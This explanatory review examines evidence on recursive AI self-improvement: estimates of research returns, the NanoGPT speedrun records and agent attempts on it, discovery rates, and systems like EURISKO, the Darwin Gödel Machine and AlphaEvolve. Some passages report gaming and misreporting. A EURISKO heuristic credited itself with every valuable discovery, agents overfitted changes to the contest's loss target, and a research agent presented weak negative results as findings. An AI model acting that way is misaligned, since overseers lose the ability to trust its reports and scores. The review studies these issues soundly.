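Using only the running cost would raise the efficiency returns from 1.07 to about 1.36. Dropping only the 9% figure would raise them to about 1.26. If the 9% figure were right, they would be about 0.1, which would rule out an explosion. That figure is the outlier, but it deserves some attention because it leaves out gains that grew as developers bought more chips, and developers could not buy more chips in a software intelligence explosion.

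### Who counts as a researcher

Counting staff or papers is a poor way to measure research effort. Someone who designs a new architecture counts the same as someone who maintains a website, and the average quality of researchers may change as a field grows. Counts for one field also leave out work in other fields that contributes to it. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, which let information skip over layers of a network. These are now part of the transformer but came largely from work on image recognition, which a count of language papers would leave out.

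A measure based on one company has a similar problem because OpenAI also uses academic research. Universities have probably added staff and compute more slowly than the leading companies, so including them would lower the measured growth in total effort and raise r. Ho and Whitfill note that there is a reason not to count universities fully, since methods from outside the leading companies may not work at the scale of the best models.

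The estimate of r can depend heavily on how effort is measured. Tadepalli reports that research and engineering staff across the sector grow by about 23% a year, and dividing his efficiency growth by that figure gives an r of about 4.4. His alternative measure, which also counts experimental compute as effort, gives about 0.8. His simulations include the lower estimate but not the higher one, because the slowest effort growth they allow is about 90% a year. Efficiency progress therefore dominates his results partly because he allowed a narrower range of effort growth than the data could support.

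AI tools make research effort even harder to measure. Tadepalli assumes that AI supplied only a small share of that effort during the period he measures. If AI supplied more, total effort grew faster than the number of staff, and r is lower than he estimates.

### When growth hasn't been steady

The simple formula also assumes that effort and efficiency have both grown at constant rates for long enough to reach a steady state. A hiring boom breaks this assumption. Suppose a field has accumulated 100 researcher-years of work and has 20 researchers, and the staff then grows at a constant percentage rate to 40 over one year. They add about 29 researcher-years, so cumulative effort rises by about 29% even though the staff doubles.

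If efficiency improves by 30% that year, r is about 1 when measured against cumulative effort, but the formula based on staff growth gives 0.4. Staff at the leading AI laboratories has grown very quickly since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so estimates that use recent headcounts may be too low. Tadepalli acknowledges a related mismatch. His staff figures mostly start in late 2022, while three of his four efficiency estimates cover roughly a decade from 2012.

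For language models, there is usually just one average rate of efficiency growth, so researchers can't check whether progress sped up after effort did or estimate λ and β separately. Some earlier estimates put λ above 1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. Ho and Whitfill call this unrealistic but hope that the ratio of λ to β is still reasonably accurate. Chess has a much better record, with ratings for programs over many years, and it gives the lowest estimate of r in the table. But chess is a narrow problem and may be a poor guide to frontier AI.

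The value of r may also change as a field advances. Eth and Davidson defend a constant r by pointing to transistors and solar panels, whose costs fell by a similar proportion with each doubling of cumulative production over several decades. They think a constant r is more plausible for AI than the main alternatives, but they admit that the evidence is indirect and that being wrong about this could overturn their analysis.

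### Whether more compute did the work

If past gains came mainly from running more and larger experiments, a very large automated workforce with a fixed supply of chips would achieve much less than the historical r implies.

Forethought's main reply is that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If a new method halves that compute, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. In the formula that Ho and Whitfill use, an efficiency gain that doubled both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments would double total research effort, so r would not need to be divided by three. AI researchers could also avoid more mistakes, stop unpromising experiments early and concentrate on methods that take little compute to test.

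This reply works if small experiments are informative enough. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, which is some evidence that they are. But if researchers have to test ideas at close to the size of the best model, and the developer keeps using all its chips to train better models, more efficient training doesn't increase the number of useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu's estimates of how easily labor replaces compute conflict because they rest on different assumptions about whether experiments need to be that large.

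In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson calculates that an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast, under one common formula in which labor and compute are moderately hard to substitute for each other. A critic objected that the ratio of labor to compute has already changed by several factors of ten without either becoming a hard limit, which suggests that the maximum speedup is higher. Davidson replied that he found this persuasive, but thought the objection was weaker if the scarce input is experiments near the size of the best models.

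### From human researchers to automated ones

Even a perfect estimate of r for human researchers might not apply to a workforce that grows as fast as an automated one could. It also wouldn't measure the value of extra intelligence. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably achieve little. If being smarter helps research a great deal, the effective r could be much higher than the historical estimates. But intelligence has plausibly grown more slowly than efficiency, so if research has to improve intelligence itself, the effective r could be lower.

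Most of the estimates also measure training efficiency rather than running costs. Training gains count fully in the growth equation only if doubling training compute doubles the amount of research the resulting system can do. Eth and Davidson think turning training gains into more capable models makes an intelligence explosion more likely. Tadepalli avoids part of the problem by giving the most weight to running costs, but his model leaves out compute for experiments and the possibility that AI becomes better than any human at choosing what to research.

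### What experiments could add

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from theory and historical statistics with the available data. In an experiment, researchers can change one input at a time instead of trying to separate trends that rose together. One of their proposals is to measure how much progress comes from better data. Patel and Han have since done this for small models and found that data mattered more than training recipes.

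They also propose giving researchers randomly assigned compute budgets and comparing how much they improve an algorithm. If researchers with a tenth of the compute made nearly as much progress as the rest, a shortage of chips would be less of an obstacle to self-improvement than the pessimistic estimates imply. Testing the resulting methods at increasing scales would show whether their gains last. The largest of those tests would need as much compute as a frontier training run, so only a few companies could run them.

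## Public contests on one fixed problem

In a public contest, everyone works towards the same goal on the same hardware, so a faster time must come from better methods or software. Each record is dated, and anyone can read the winning code. A late entrant therefore starts with everything earlier contestants found, like the newcomer in the argument about easy gains. If that argument is right, the first records should bring large gains for little work, and later records should take more work and bring smaller gains.

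The NanoGPT speedrun has one of the most complete histories of these contests. Contestants train a small language model with 124 million parameters until its loss on unseen web text falls to 3.28. The record is the fastest time on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Contestants can change almost anything except the data. Because results vary from run to run, anyone who changes the training method must repeat the run often enough to show that the average loss meets the target.

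### The records

The project's page, copied in Trendshift's *Modded-NanoGPT*, lists the first 23 records. The contest began with a plain 45-minute reproduction of OpenAI's GPT-2 by Karpathy and others. The table shows how much each later record cut the time.

| Record | Date | Minutes | Cut | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Jun 2024 | 31.4 | 30% | Better learning rate and position encoding |
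| 3 | Oct 2024 | 24.9 | 21% | Muon optimizer |
| 4 | Oct 2024 | 22.3 | 10% | Improvements to Muon |
| 5 | Oct 2024 | 15.2 | 32% | Several updates to the network design |
| 6 | Oct 2024 | 13.1 | 14% | Muon's extra work shared among the chips |
| 7 | Oct 2024 | 12.0 | 8% | New version of PyTorch |
| 8 | Nov 2024 | 10.8 | 10% | Separate input and output layers |
| 9 | Nov 2024 | 8.2 | 24% | Shortcuts between layers |
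| 10 | Nov 2024 | 7.8 | 5% | Less precise arithmetic |
| 11 | Nov 2024 | 7.2 | 8% | More shortcuts, doubled learning rate |
| 12 | Nov 2024 | 5.03 | 30% | FlexAttention |
| 13 | Nov 2024 | 4.66 | 7% | Attention span that grows during training |
| 14 | Dec 2024 | 4.41 | 5% | Extra word representations |
| 15 | Dec 2024 | 3.95 | 10% | Rearranged representations, faster code |
| 16 | Dec 2024 | 3.80 | 4% | Changes to attention |
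| 17 | Dec 2024 | 3.57 | 6% | One attention layer removed |
| 18 | Jan 2025 | 3.40 | 5% | One setting lowered from 30 to 15 |
| 19 | Jan 2025 | 3.14 | 8% | 8-bit arithmetic in the output layer |
| 20 | Jan 2025 | 2.99 | 5% | Several changes to attention and Muon |
| 21 | Jan 2025 | 2.93 | 2% | Smaller batches of text |
| 22 | May 2025 | 2.99 | 0.8% | Faster communication between chips |
| 23 | May 2025 | 2.98 | 0.4% | Communication during computation |

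Records 2 to 12 cut the time by an average of 18% each, and records 13 to 21 by about 6%. In *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT*, METR (2026) counts 77 records up to March 2026, when the time was 1.43 minutes. The 54 records after number 23 therefore cut the time by an average of just over 1% each.

The decline wasn't smooth. Record 12 cut the time by 30% because the contestant adopted FlexAttention, a newly released PyTorch tool that handles attention (the step in which a model relates each word to others in the text) more efficiently. The tool's release had created a small overhang, a gain that wasn't available much earlier and that no contestant had yet used.

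Record 22 looks slower than record 21 because the organizers changed the timing rules in between. They stopped giving contestants ten untimed training steps and banned a compiler setting that saved about three seconds. Those changes and a newer version of PyTorch added almost five seconds to record 21, more than twice what records 22 and 23 saved together. Times also vary slightly even on identical hardware, so contestants now rerun the previous record on their own machine. The organizers then subtract only the improvement from the official time.

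Nobody set a record between late January and late May 2025, and the record time stayed near three minutes until July. It then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds by October, so the earlier plateau did not mean the contest was nearly out of ideas. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes with rough estimates of what each saved. The largest savings, about four seconds each, came from varying the attention span and the batch size. Six were engineering changes, such as fetching data while the chips were busy.

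Late entrants found gains harder to get. Three Yale students tried dozens of changes that failed before they found one that worked (djdumpling, 2026). In May 2026, that change cut the record by 0.6 seconds, or about 0.7%, to 81.2 seconds.

### What each percent cost

We can learn little about returns from the size of a record unless we know how much work went into it. In *Expenditure Horizon*, METR (2026) estimated the work behind the whole contest. It interviewed two prolific contributors, who remembered spending about 140 hours on six records that together improved the time by 9.8%. For the other records, METR used a language model to estimate the hours from the code. The model's estimates for the six known records were too low, so METR multiplied all its estimates by 1.58.

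The total labor came to about 1,650 hours up to April 2026, worth $250,000 at $150 an hour. Until about record 19, each 1% improvement cost around $200 of labor. After that, each took about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labor. At those rates, 40 hours of work cut training time by about 26% in the early period and 2.5% later.

The effort required then leveled off while training became roughly twice as fast. METR found this surprising and doubts it would hold over a wider range. The two contributors said that good ideas were getting scarcer but their own tools and intuition were improving. They spent most of their time on ideas that failed. These figures are rough, and the language model's estimates for individual records were poor. It estimated about seven hours for one record that the contributor remembered taking 40.

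Much of the early progress took little work because other people had already done the research. METR sorted the records by where their ideas came from. Ideas imported directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ideas made it another 3.0 times as fast, and ideas invented in the contest made it another 1.6 times as fast. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, while a third of the later records were inventions. METR estimates that original ideas took about eight times as much work per 1% gain as copied ones.

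The first contestants were catching up with the wider field. They could make big gains quickly because the starting code lacked methods that the field already had. A newcomer to frontier research could do the same only if the leading laboratories had neglected a well-known method.

The estimate of r, the returns to research effort, also depends on whose work is counted. After record 19, training became about 2.3 times as fast while contestants' cumulative hours rose about fivefold, which gives an r of roughly 0.5. If the earlier research they borrowed was worth another 10,000 hours (an invented figure), total effort rose by only 13%, and r is about 7. The contest has much better dates and training times than most records of algorithmic progress, but these data don't determine how much outside work to count.

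### Records by AI agents

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could reproduce the contest's past improvements. In each of 19 tasks, an agent received the code for one record and had to produce the next improvement. Some versions also included hints, such as pseudocode or a paper-style description. The best models of the time struggled even with detailed hints.

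Newer models may have learned the later improvements from their training data. When METR started agents from record 12, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply known speedrun improvements and named one from record 14. A test that starts from old code can therefore greatly overstate an agent's ability to find new improvements.

Official records are better evidence, since nobody had published the new code before. METR found four credited to AI agents by April 2026, each with a human co-contributor:

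- Hiverge improved the way chips share the training work and adjusted the shortcuts between layers.
- Locus combined several steps of the loss calculation into one.
- Aster made the code use memory more efficiently.
- Station raised the minimum learning rate and started training on shorter pieces of text. It also discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

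METR judged all four to be shallow or moderately deep, and none contained an idea invented from scratch. But the same was true of many recent human records, so four cases aren't enough to conclude that agents have shallower ideas. The teams didn't disclose how much compute they used, and nobody outside them knows how many attempts failed or how much people guided the agents.

In June 2026, Wang (2026) reported that the company Recursive, in its work on using AI to improve AI, had cut the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds. A 3% gain is large for this stage of the contest, but we can't tell from one record whether the system could do it again.

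Karpathy's "autoresearch" agent made training about 11% faster, mostly by changing settings, but it worked on a different project called nanochat. The nanochat contest is to train, as quickly as possible, a model that beats GPT-2's score on a set of tests. An example in Mintlify's guide takes about three hours. According to metacriticcapital's *Recursive self-improvement*, the agent beat a record that Karpathy held. There had probably been much less competition to speed up nanochat than the speedrun code, so there was more left for an agent to find.

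According to a summary in Backlist's *NanoGPT-Bench*, autoresearch and two commercial coding agents mostly tuned settings on the speedrun and recovered only 9.3% of the progress that people had made over several months.

### Agents with a budget

RE-Bench, which METR released in 2024, gave people and agents the same seven AI research tasks, starting solutions and access to chips. Agents did better on small budgets and people did better on large ones. METR's expenditure horizon is the budget at which people and agents do equally well.

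METR tested six models on the speedrun, starting from the code for record 78. Earlier agents had already contributed to that code, so the test is close to what a newcomer would face. Each run had a budget of up to $10,000, and each agent could use 32 chips at once and work for up to five days.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR reran their code. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 gained the most, about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 gained about 1%. At $2,500 per 1%, people would have gained about 4% for the same $10,000.

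The comparison depends heavily on the cost of human work. If a 1% gain cost people $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would fall from $3,300 to $120, and if it cost them $10,000, the horizon would rise to $14,400. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most agent runs, and METR thinks the agents used the chips inefficiently. It expects a better setup to reduce the cost but not to raise the largest gain much, because the agents' progress had already slowed.

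The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the changes by the two best models and would have accepted about 70% of their ideas. Those ideas accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. He rejected some changes, such as freezing part of the network just before the loss reached 3.28, because they were too closely fitted to this one target. He called the agents' work "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought it less useful for other models. GPT-5.5 had produced about 650 variants, most of them combinations of the same few settings.

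His favorite was GPT-5.5's redesign of how the program loads data. The model had studied the timing of each training step and found wasted time, which is the kind of work people often do in the contest. So the agents didn't only tune settings, though tuning took most of their effort.

Other agents did better on a version of the speedrun that focuses on the optimizer and counts training steps instead of time. In May 2026, agents run by Prime Intellect, an AI company, got down to 2,930 steps when the human record was 2,990. They carried out about 10,000 training runs and were very good at tuning and combining known methods. But they struggled to invent new methods and needed new human records to keep improving.

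By the time of a later comparison by Prime Intellect, the human record had fallen from a baseline of 3,290 steps to 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726, closing 82% of that gap, while Opus 4.8 closed 39%. Fable 5 ran for longer, but after the first day it had already saved 280 steps, compared with 110 for Opus 4.8.

Fable 5 then took almost eight more days to save another 284 steps, so its daily progress fell to about an eighth of the first day's. Returns fell quickly within a single run, as the apple-picking model predicts, but not to zero. The better AI model also got further before its progress slowed.

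Results like these are hard to summarize in one score. In *Metrics of Agent Ability*, METR (2026) suggests that a score at a fixed budget is enough if agents soon stop improving as the budget grows. If they keep improving, the score depends too much on the budget chosen, and reporting the whole curve makes more sense. If an agent beats people at every budget, there is no crossing point to use as the expenditure horizon. Evaluators would then have to compare how much people and agents spend to reach the same score.

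METR also quotes McFadyen and colleagues, who found that newer models improve mainly by completing more tasks and doing so more reliably, and less by lowering costs. If that holds for AI research, a new system could find improvements that older ones would have missed at any budget. An evaluation at one small budget might not detect this.

### Have discoveries sped up elsewhere?

One contest could easily be unusual, so Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for changes in the pace of public discoveries across several fields. In METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), they found a sharp rise in discoveries of software vulnerabilities, a likely rise in mathematical results and no clear change in algorithmic optimization.

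Developers of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, disclosed nine vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 36 by late June 2026. For the encryption library OpenSSL, the number rose from six in 2025 to 39 by early August 2026. In both projects, AI tools or companies received credit for many of the new finds.

The number of important discoveries can grow more slowly than the total. Severe vulnerabilities generally increased less than minor ones. Across all software, the number of newly disclosed vulnerabilities rose by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number known to have been exploited rose by 10%. Attackers may still exploit some of the others later.

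Mathematics is harder to measure. Monthly submissions of new papers in combinatorics roughly doubled between January and July 2026, but the count doesn't measure how many contained valuable results. Cunningham and Rush also checked several old lists of open problems and found three problems that AI had helped solve in full or in part in 2026. They consider this weak evidence of acceleration.

They examined seven series of algorithmic improvements, including the speedrun. AI had contributed to records in only two of them, and none showed a clear acceleration:

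- The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 Elo points a year since 2013. One change in its main code credits a language model, a patch that made the program 0.6% faster but set no Elo record.
- The commercial optimization program Gurobi became 13% faster in 2022 and only 0.6% faster in 2025.
- On CIFAR-10, a small image-recognition contest, Hiverge's AI system cut the training time of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, but some earlier human records brought gains of similar size.

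Cunningham and Rush found the lack of acceleration puzzling because AI systems had recently set records on many individual optimization problems. They suggest that people may have spent much more on using AI to find vulnerabilities. Some kinds of problem may also suit language models better, and AI laboratories may be keeping their best algorithms secret. The speedrun did progress steadily from September 2025, after months of little progress, and contestants may have used AI without saying so.

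If AI had created a large new supply of easy gains in these public problems, their records should have started to fall faster. By August 2026 they had not visibly done so. This is evidence against such a supply in well-studied public problems, but much weaker evidence about private research.

### What a small contest leaves out

The speedrun tests only part of AI research. Its rules don't allow changes to the training data, which Patel and Han found to be the larger source of gains in small models. One contestant reached 2.77 minutes in January 2025 by changing how the program splits text into pieces, but the time didn't count because the rules don't allow that change either.

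Contestants can also test an idea in under two minutes. Both of METR's interviewees had spent only about $3,000–4,000 on computing for all their records, some of it from a sponsor. One said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." At a frontier laboratory, a full test of a new training method may cost millions of dollars. An agent that succeeds by trying hundreds of small changes would lose much of its advantage there.

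In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach uses the speedrun to complement his experiments on how algorithmic gains grow with scale. The speedrun is held at one scale, so it can't be used to measure that growth. Returns can fall at that scale while larger models still have plenty of easy gains left.

Some of the contest's methods do work on larger models. In October 2024, when the speedrun code was about three and a half times as fast as the original, its developers used it to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters. This was 12 times as large as the contest's model, though still very small by the standards of 2026. According to the project's page, training it to match GPT-2 on a common reasoning test cost $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version, or about 2.5 times less.

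## Experiments with systems that improve themselves

In self-improvement experiments, an improvement can make the system better at finding the next one, whereas a faster training program in the speedrun doesn't help the contestants find the next speedup. Researchers have tried self-improvement with a program's rules of thumb, a language model's training data, the code around a model, and the algorithms that train its successor.

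Self-improving systems often make fast gains and then slow down, but this can happen while many improvements remain. If the language model inside the system never changes, it may have found all the improvements it can, and a stronger model would find more. The test may also be too easy or too noisy to measure further gains, or the budget may have run out. A shortage of improvements becomes the most likely explanation only when a stronger model, with a bigger budget and a better test, still finds few.

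### EURISKO and its rules of thumb

In 1976 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat introduced AM, a program that looked for interesting ideas in elementary mathematics. Each idea was a short Lisp program, and AM made new ideas by changing and combining old ones. It used 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb, to guide the search. Starting from sets, AM rediscovered numbers, prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture about sums of primes.

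AM's success rate then fell because its definitions had grown from a couple of lines to half a page, and a blind change to that much code seldom produces anything useful. Lenat thought AM needed new heuristics for the new subjects it had reached, but it had no way to make them. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes a successor that could rewrite its own heuristics.

EURISKO examined, changed and scored its own heuristics as it did other items. In one run, a heuristic had worked so often that another heuristic led EURISKO to try making it more general. EURISKO replaced an "and" in its conditions with an "or". The new version seemed relevant more often but wasn't useful any more often, so EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. One rule that survived was never to replace an "and" with an "or" in a heuristic's conditions.

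For years, changes to Lenat's heuristics had almost always produced useless results. Each heuristic consisted of two large blocks of code, an "if" and a "then", and many of these blocks were longer than a page. Lenat divided them into dozens of small fields with narrow purposes, which cut the average block from 60 lines to 3. After that, many of the changes produced useful heuristics.

Lenat argued, both on his own and with John Seely Brown, that AM had benefited from a lucky match between Lisp and mathematics. A small change to the Lisp definition of one mathematical idea often gives the definition of another. Lisp did not match heuristics in this way, so Lenat had to create a match, and EURISKO had to keep adding new kinds of field to preserve it.

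EURISKO's best-known success came in a war game called Traveller. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes the 1981 championship, in which players had a trillion imaginary credits to design a fleet under hundreds of pages of rules. Most entrants brought about 20 large ships, each with one enormous gun. Lenat had started EURISKO from a similar design. After many simulated battles, it arrived at 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armored and covered in small weapons. Lenat reported that the simulations had taken about 1,300 hours of computer time.

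EURISKO's fleet won, although nobody connected with the program had played the game. The organizers then changed the rules, and a very different fleet won in 1982. Many of the first fleet's design rules had become useless, but most of the general heuristics still worked.

Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for EURISKO's victories and the program 40%. After every 12 hours or so of computer time, he went through the results, deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded the ones he liked. We therefore can't tell from the victories how far EURISKO would have got alone.

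EURISKO's results also depended on the subject. Few people had searched Traveller's rules for loopholes, and EURISKO found many. In elementary mathematics, it considered about a thousand new concepts in 500 hours and found 200 of them interesting, but it produced no powerful new heuristics specific to mathematics. Lenat suspected that great mathematicians had left little for a shallow search to find, though he also thought the rigid way he had organized the program's mathematical knowledge might be to blame. He advised choosing a field that was "as little explored as possible".

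That fits the argument that existing researchers take the easy gains first, but it is weak support. Lenat drew the lesson from the same results that it explains, and he acknowledged that this was circular.

EURISKO was worst at improving its most basic parts. Its attempts to rewrite its own control code always caused bugs. One heuristic earned almost the highest possible score by listing itself as a discoverer of every valuable new conjecture. Lenat eventually had to put some of the code where the program couldn't change it.

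Ken Haase later rebuilt parts of AM and EURISKO at MIT. In *Discovery Systems* (1987), he argues that discovery stops when a program can't use its new concepts to form further ones. The step that took AM from sets to numbers worked only once, because it could recognize only a few simple patterns in lists and its output contained none of them. On this account, AM stalled with most of mathematics still unexplored.

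### Training on a model's own answers

A language model can produce some of its own training data. It answers many questions several times each, a judge picks out the good answers, and developers train the model on those. The improved model then answers more questions. The judge may be a program that runs code or checks answers against a known solution, or it may be the model itself.

A model can learn from its own judgments only if it recognizes good answers better than it produces them. The generation–verification gap measures this as the rise in average quality from keeping only the answers that the model judges to be good.

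Suppose a model gets 40% of its answers right. When it judges those answers, it accepts 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it keeps 32 right ones and 18 wrong ones, so 64% of the training data is correct. The gap between 64% and the original 40% is 24 points. If the model accepted right and wrong answers equally often, the data would still be 40% correct and the gap would be zero.

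Now suppose training raises the model's accuracy to 64%. The remaining mistakes are mostly the kind the judge failed to catch before, so it now accepts 60% of wrong answers. The next set of training data is 70% correct, only 6 points above the model's own accuracy. The model still has plenty to learn, but it can no longer reliably select correct answers to train on.

Early studies found a similar slowdown. In *Beyond Human Data* (2023), Avi Singh and colleagues used outside checks to select answers. Further rounds of training kept improving results in mathematics, but on programming problems most of the gain came in the first round and later rounds made results worse. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Yuda Song and colleagues studied models that judged their own answers. Gains ran out after a few rounds, and the answers became less varied.

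R-Zero, a 2025 system by Chengsong Huang and colleagues, also generated its own questions. One copy of a model wrote problems for another to solve, and the solver's most common answer counted as correct. Over three rounds the problems got harder, and the share of these answers that were actually correct fell from 79% to 63%. A stronger judge of the answers might have kept the process going.

When chess and Go programs train against themselves, the rules always determine who won. AI research has no such easy and perfectly reliable check, because testing a new training method usually takes an experiment.

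### Rewriting the code around a fixed model

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a theoretical system called the Gödel machine, which rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical for real AI systems. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a change helps instead of requiring a proof.

The system starts with one simple coding agent, which consists of a language model, two tools and some instructions. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favoring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent analyzes records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The new version joins the archive if it can still edit code.

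After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, up from 20%. It had gained tools for viewing and editing specific parts of a file. It also made several attempts at each task and used a second model to choose the best one.

Much of this progress was probably catch-up, since the researchers had deliberately started with a basic agent. The improved agent was about as good as the best open-source agent whose score the SWE-bench team had reproduced, but worse than the best closed ones. But on Polyglot, another coding test, it beat Aider, which people had been developing and testing on that test for over a year.

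The Polyglot scores also show how a small test can exaggerate progress. The score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used during the search, but from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full test, a gain nearly a third smaller. A system that picks the best of many agents by a noisy score tends to pick one that was lucky.

Zhang and colleagues ran two control experiments. In the first, the original agent made all the changes, so improved agents never improved others. Scores rose early but soon leveled off. In the second, the system kept no archive and always built on its latest version, so one bad change made later progress harder. The full system scored higher than both controls on both tests.

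The first control is good evidence that the improved agents were better at making further improvements, but it doesn't show that progress accelerated. Two of the best agent's ancestors, at rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, though later changes more than made up for these drops.

The researchers also tried the improved agents with other models and on the test they had not trained for:

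| Test | Original agent | Improved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, agent developed on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, agent developed on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The same code gained 40.5 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 30 points with the older model used in the search, so the older model was part of the reason the score stopped at 50%. If the test in the last row had 200 tasks, as the comparisons between models did, the gain there is small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

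A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost a lot in model fees, so nobody knows whether more rounds would have kept helping. The language model and the rules for choosing agents from the archive stayed fixed throughout. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting a future version retrain its own model, which would need far more compute.

Later systems can change more of themselves or search for improvements differently. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, which can also rewrite the procedure they use to modify themselves and have improved in several fields. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent partly by all its descendants. This makes sense if an agent with a mediocre score can have excellent successors. Another system, Live-SWE-Agent, changes its tools while working on a task.

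### Improving the training of the next model

Google's AlphaEvolve works on algorithms rather than its own code. As *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains, the system keeps a population of programs, and a language model makes altered copies of the better ones. An evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results. AlphaEvolve has worked on data-center scheduling, circuit design and matrix multiplication, according to *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025).

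AlphaEvolve made one of Gemini's training routines 23% faster. AlphaEvolve relies on Gemini models, so this was a form of self-improvement, but it cut Gemini's total training time by only 1%.

The two figures differ because the routine is a small part of training. Making it 1.23 times as fast cuts its running time by about 19%. For that to save 1% of total training time, the routine must originally have taken about 5% of the total. Even if the routine took no time, training would be only about 5% shorter.

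AlphaEvolve's returns would fall even if it kept finding equally good improvements to the same routine. A second speedup of 23% would save another 0.8% of the original training time, and a third would save less than 0.7%. AlphaEvolve could also move on to other routines, but doubling training efficiency would take about 69 separate savings of 1%. If efficiency triples every year, as in Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, a 1% saving is about three days' progress.

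People still do much of the setup for these searches. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months working out which goals and constraints would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. If the goal is poorly specified, a useless program can score highly, much as EURISKO's self-crediting heuristic did.

The general method has also spread. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matched or beat the published results of Google's AlphaEvolve on five of nine problems. A similar search method alone would therefore give a newcomer little advantage, though Google can still apply its method to its own models, chips and internal code.

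### Many agents at once

A self-improving system could also run more copies of itself. In an October 2026 review, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that extra agents help people solve many problems faster but do much less to solve harder ones. Naam writes that the clearest evidence from larger teams points to logarithmic returns or worse. With logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase in agents brings the same fixed gain.

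Growth models usually assume a much higher λ, the exponent that relates research labor to the pace of progress. Naam notes that Chan and colleagues assume that doubling research labor makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast, which corresponds to a λ of about 1.4. If λ were 0.5, doubling the pace would take four times as many researchers. At 0.2 it would take 32 times as many, and at 0.1, 1,024 times as many.

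Logarithmic returns are weaker than any of these. If research effort depends on the logarithm of the number of AI researchers, the growth equation for full automation becomes:

growth rate = δ · log(c · A) · A^(−β)

For any β above zero, the logarithm eventually grows more slowly than A^β as A rises. The growth rate then falls, so adding agents isn't enough to sustain an acceleration when ideas are getting harder to find.

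Returns can fall this sharply because copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* makes this argument and adds that few people could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks for agents every day. Suppose a test has 100 problems. On 40 of them, each attempt succeeds one time in five, and on the other 60 the model never succeeds. One agent solves about 8 problems, ten solve about 36, and a hundred solve 40. A million agents would also solve 40, but a stronger model might solve some of the rest.

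In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown and colleagues measured how repeated attempts affect the share of tasks a model solves. On a set of software repair tasks, one model solved 15.9% with a single attempt and 56% with 250 attempts, a gain of about five percentage points each time the number of attempts doubled. A task counted as solved if any attempt passed the tests. For tasks without an automatic check, common methods of choosing the best answer stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

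There are good reasons to doubt Naam's longest extrapolation, from about a hundred agents to a billion. That is a factor of ten million, and he says there is less experimental data than he would like. A score on a fixed test also can't rise above 100%, while growth models describe the pace of research. If much of AI research consists of separate problems that current models can already solve, solving them faster would matter a great deal.

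Coordination between agents may also improve. In *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), Epoch AI notes that many multi-agent systems rely on elaborate prompts and expects this to change. Agents trained as a team might divide tasks better and duplicate less of each other's work. Trammell treats such improvements as a separate technology, whose rate of progress could determine when an explosion happens.

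OpenAI announced that around 10,000 agents had worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. This suggests that large groups of agents can do impressive work, but it doesn't show how much the size of the group contributed. Measuring that would require giving the same problem to 100 agents and to 1,000.

### Research without an automatic score

All these systems do best when a program can score each attempt. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions that can't be scored this way. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and asked an agent to write a paper on each. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers.

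The agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model credits, further credits for chips, and web access. It did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agent's initial ideas were close to those of the human researchers. But it tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. In both runs, it gave up its most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed its approach afterwards.

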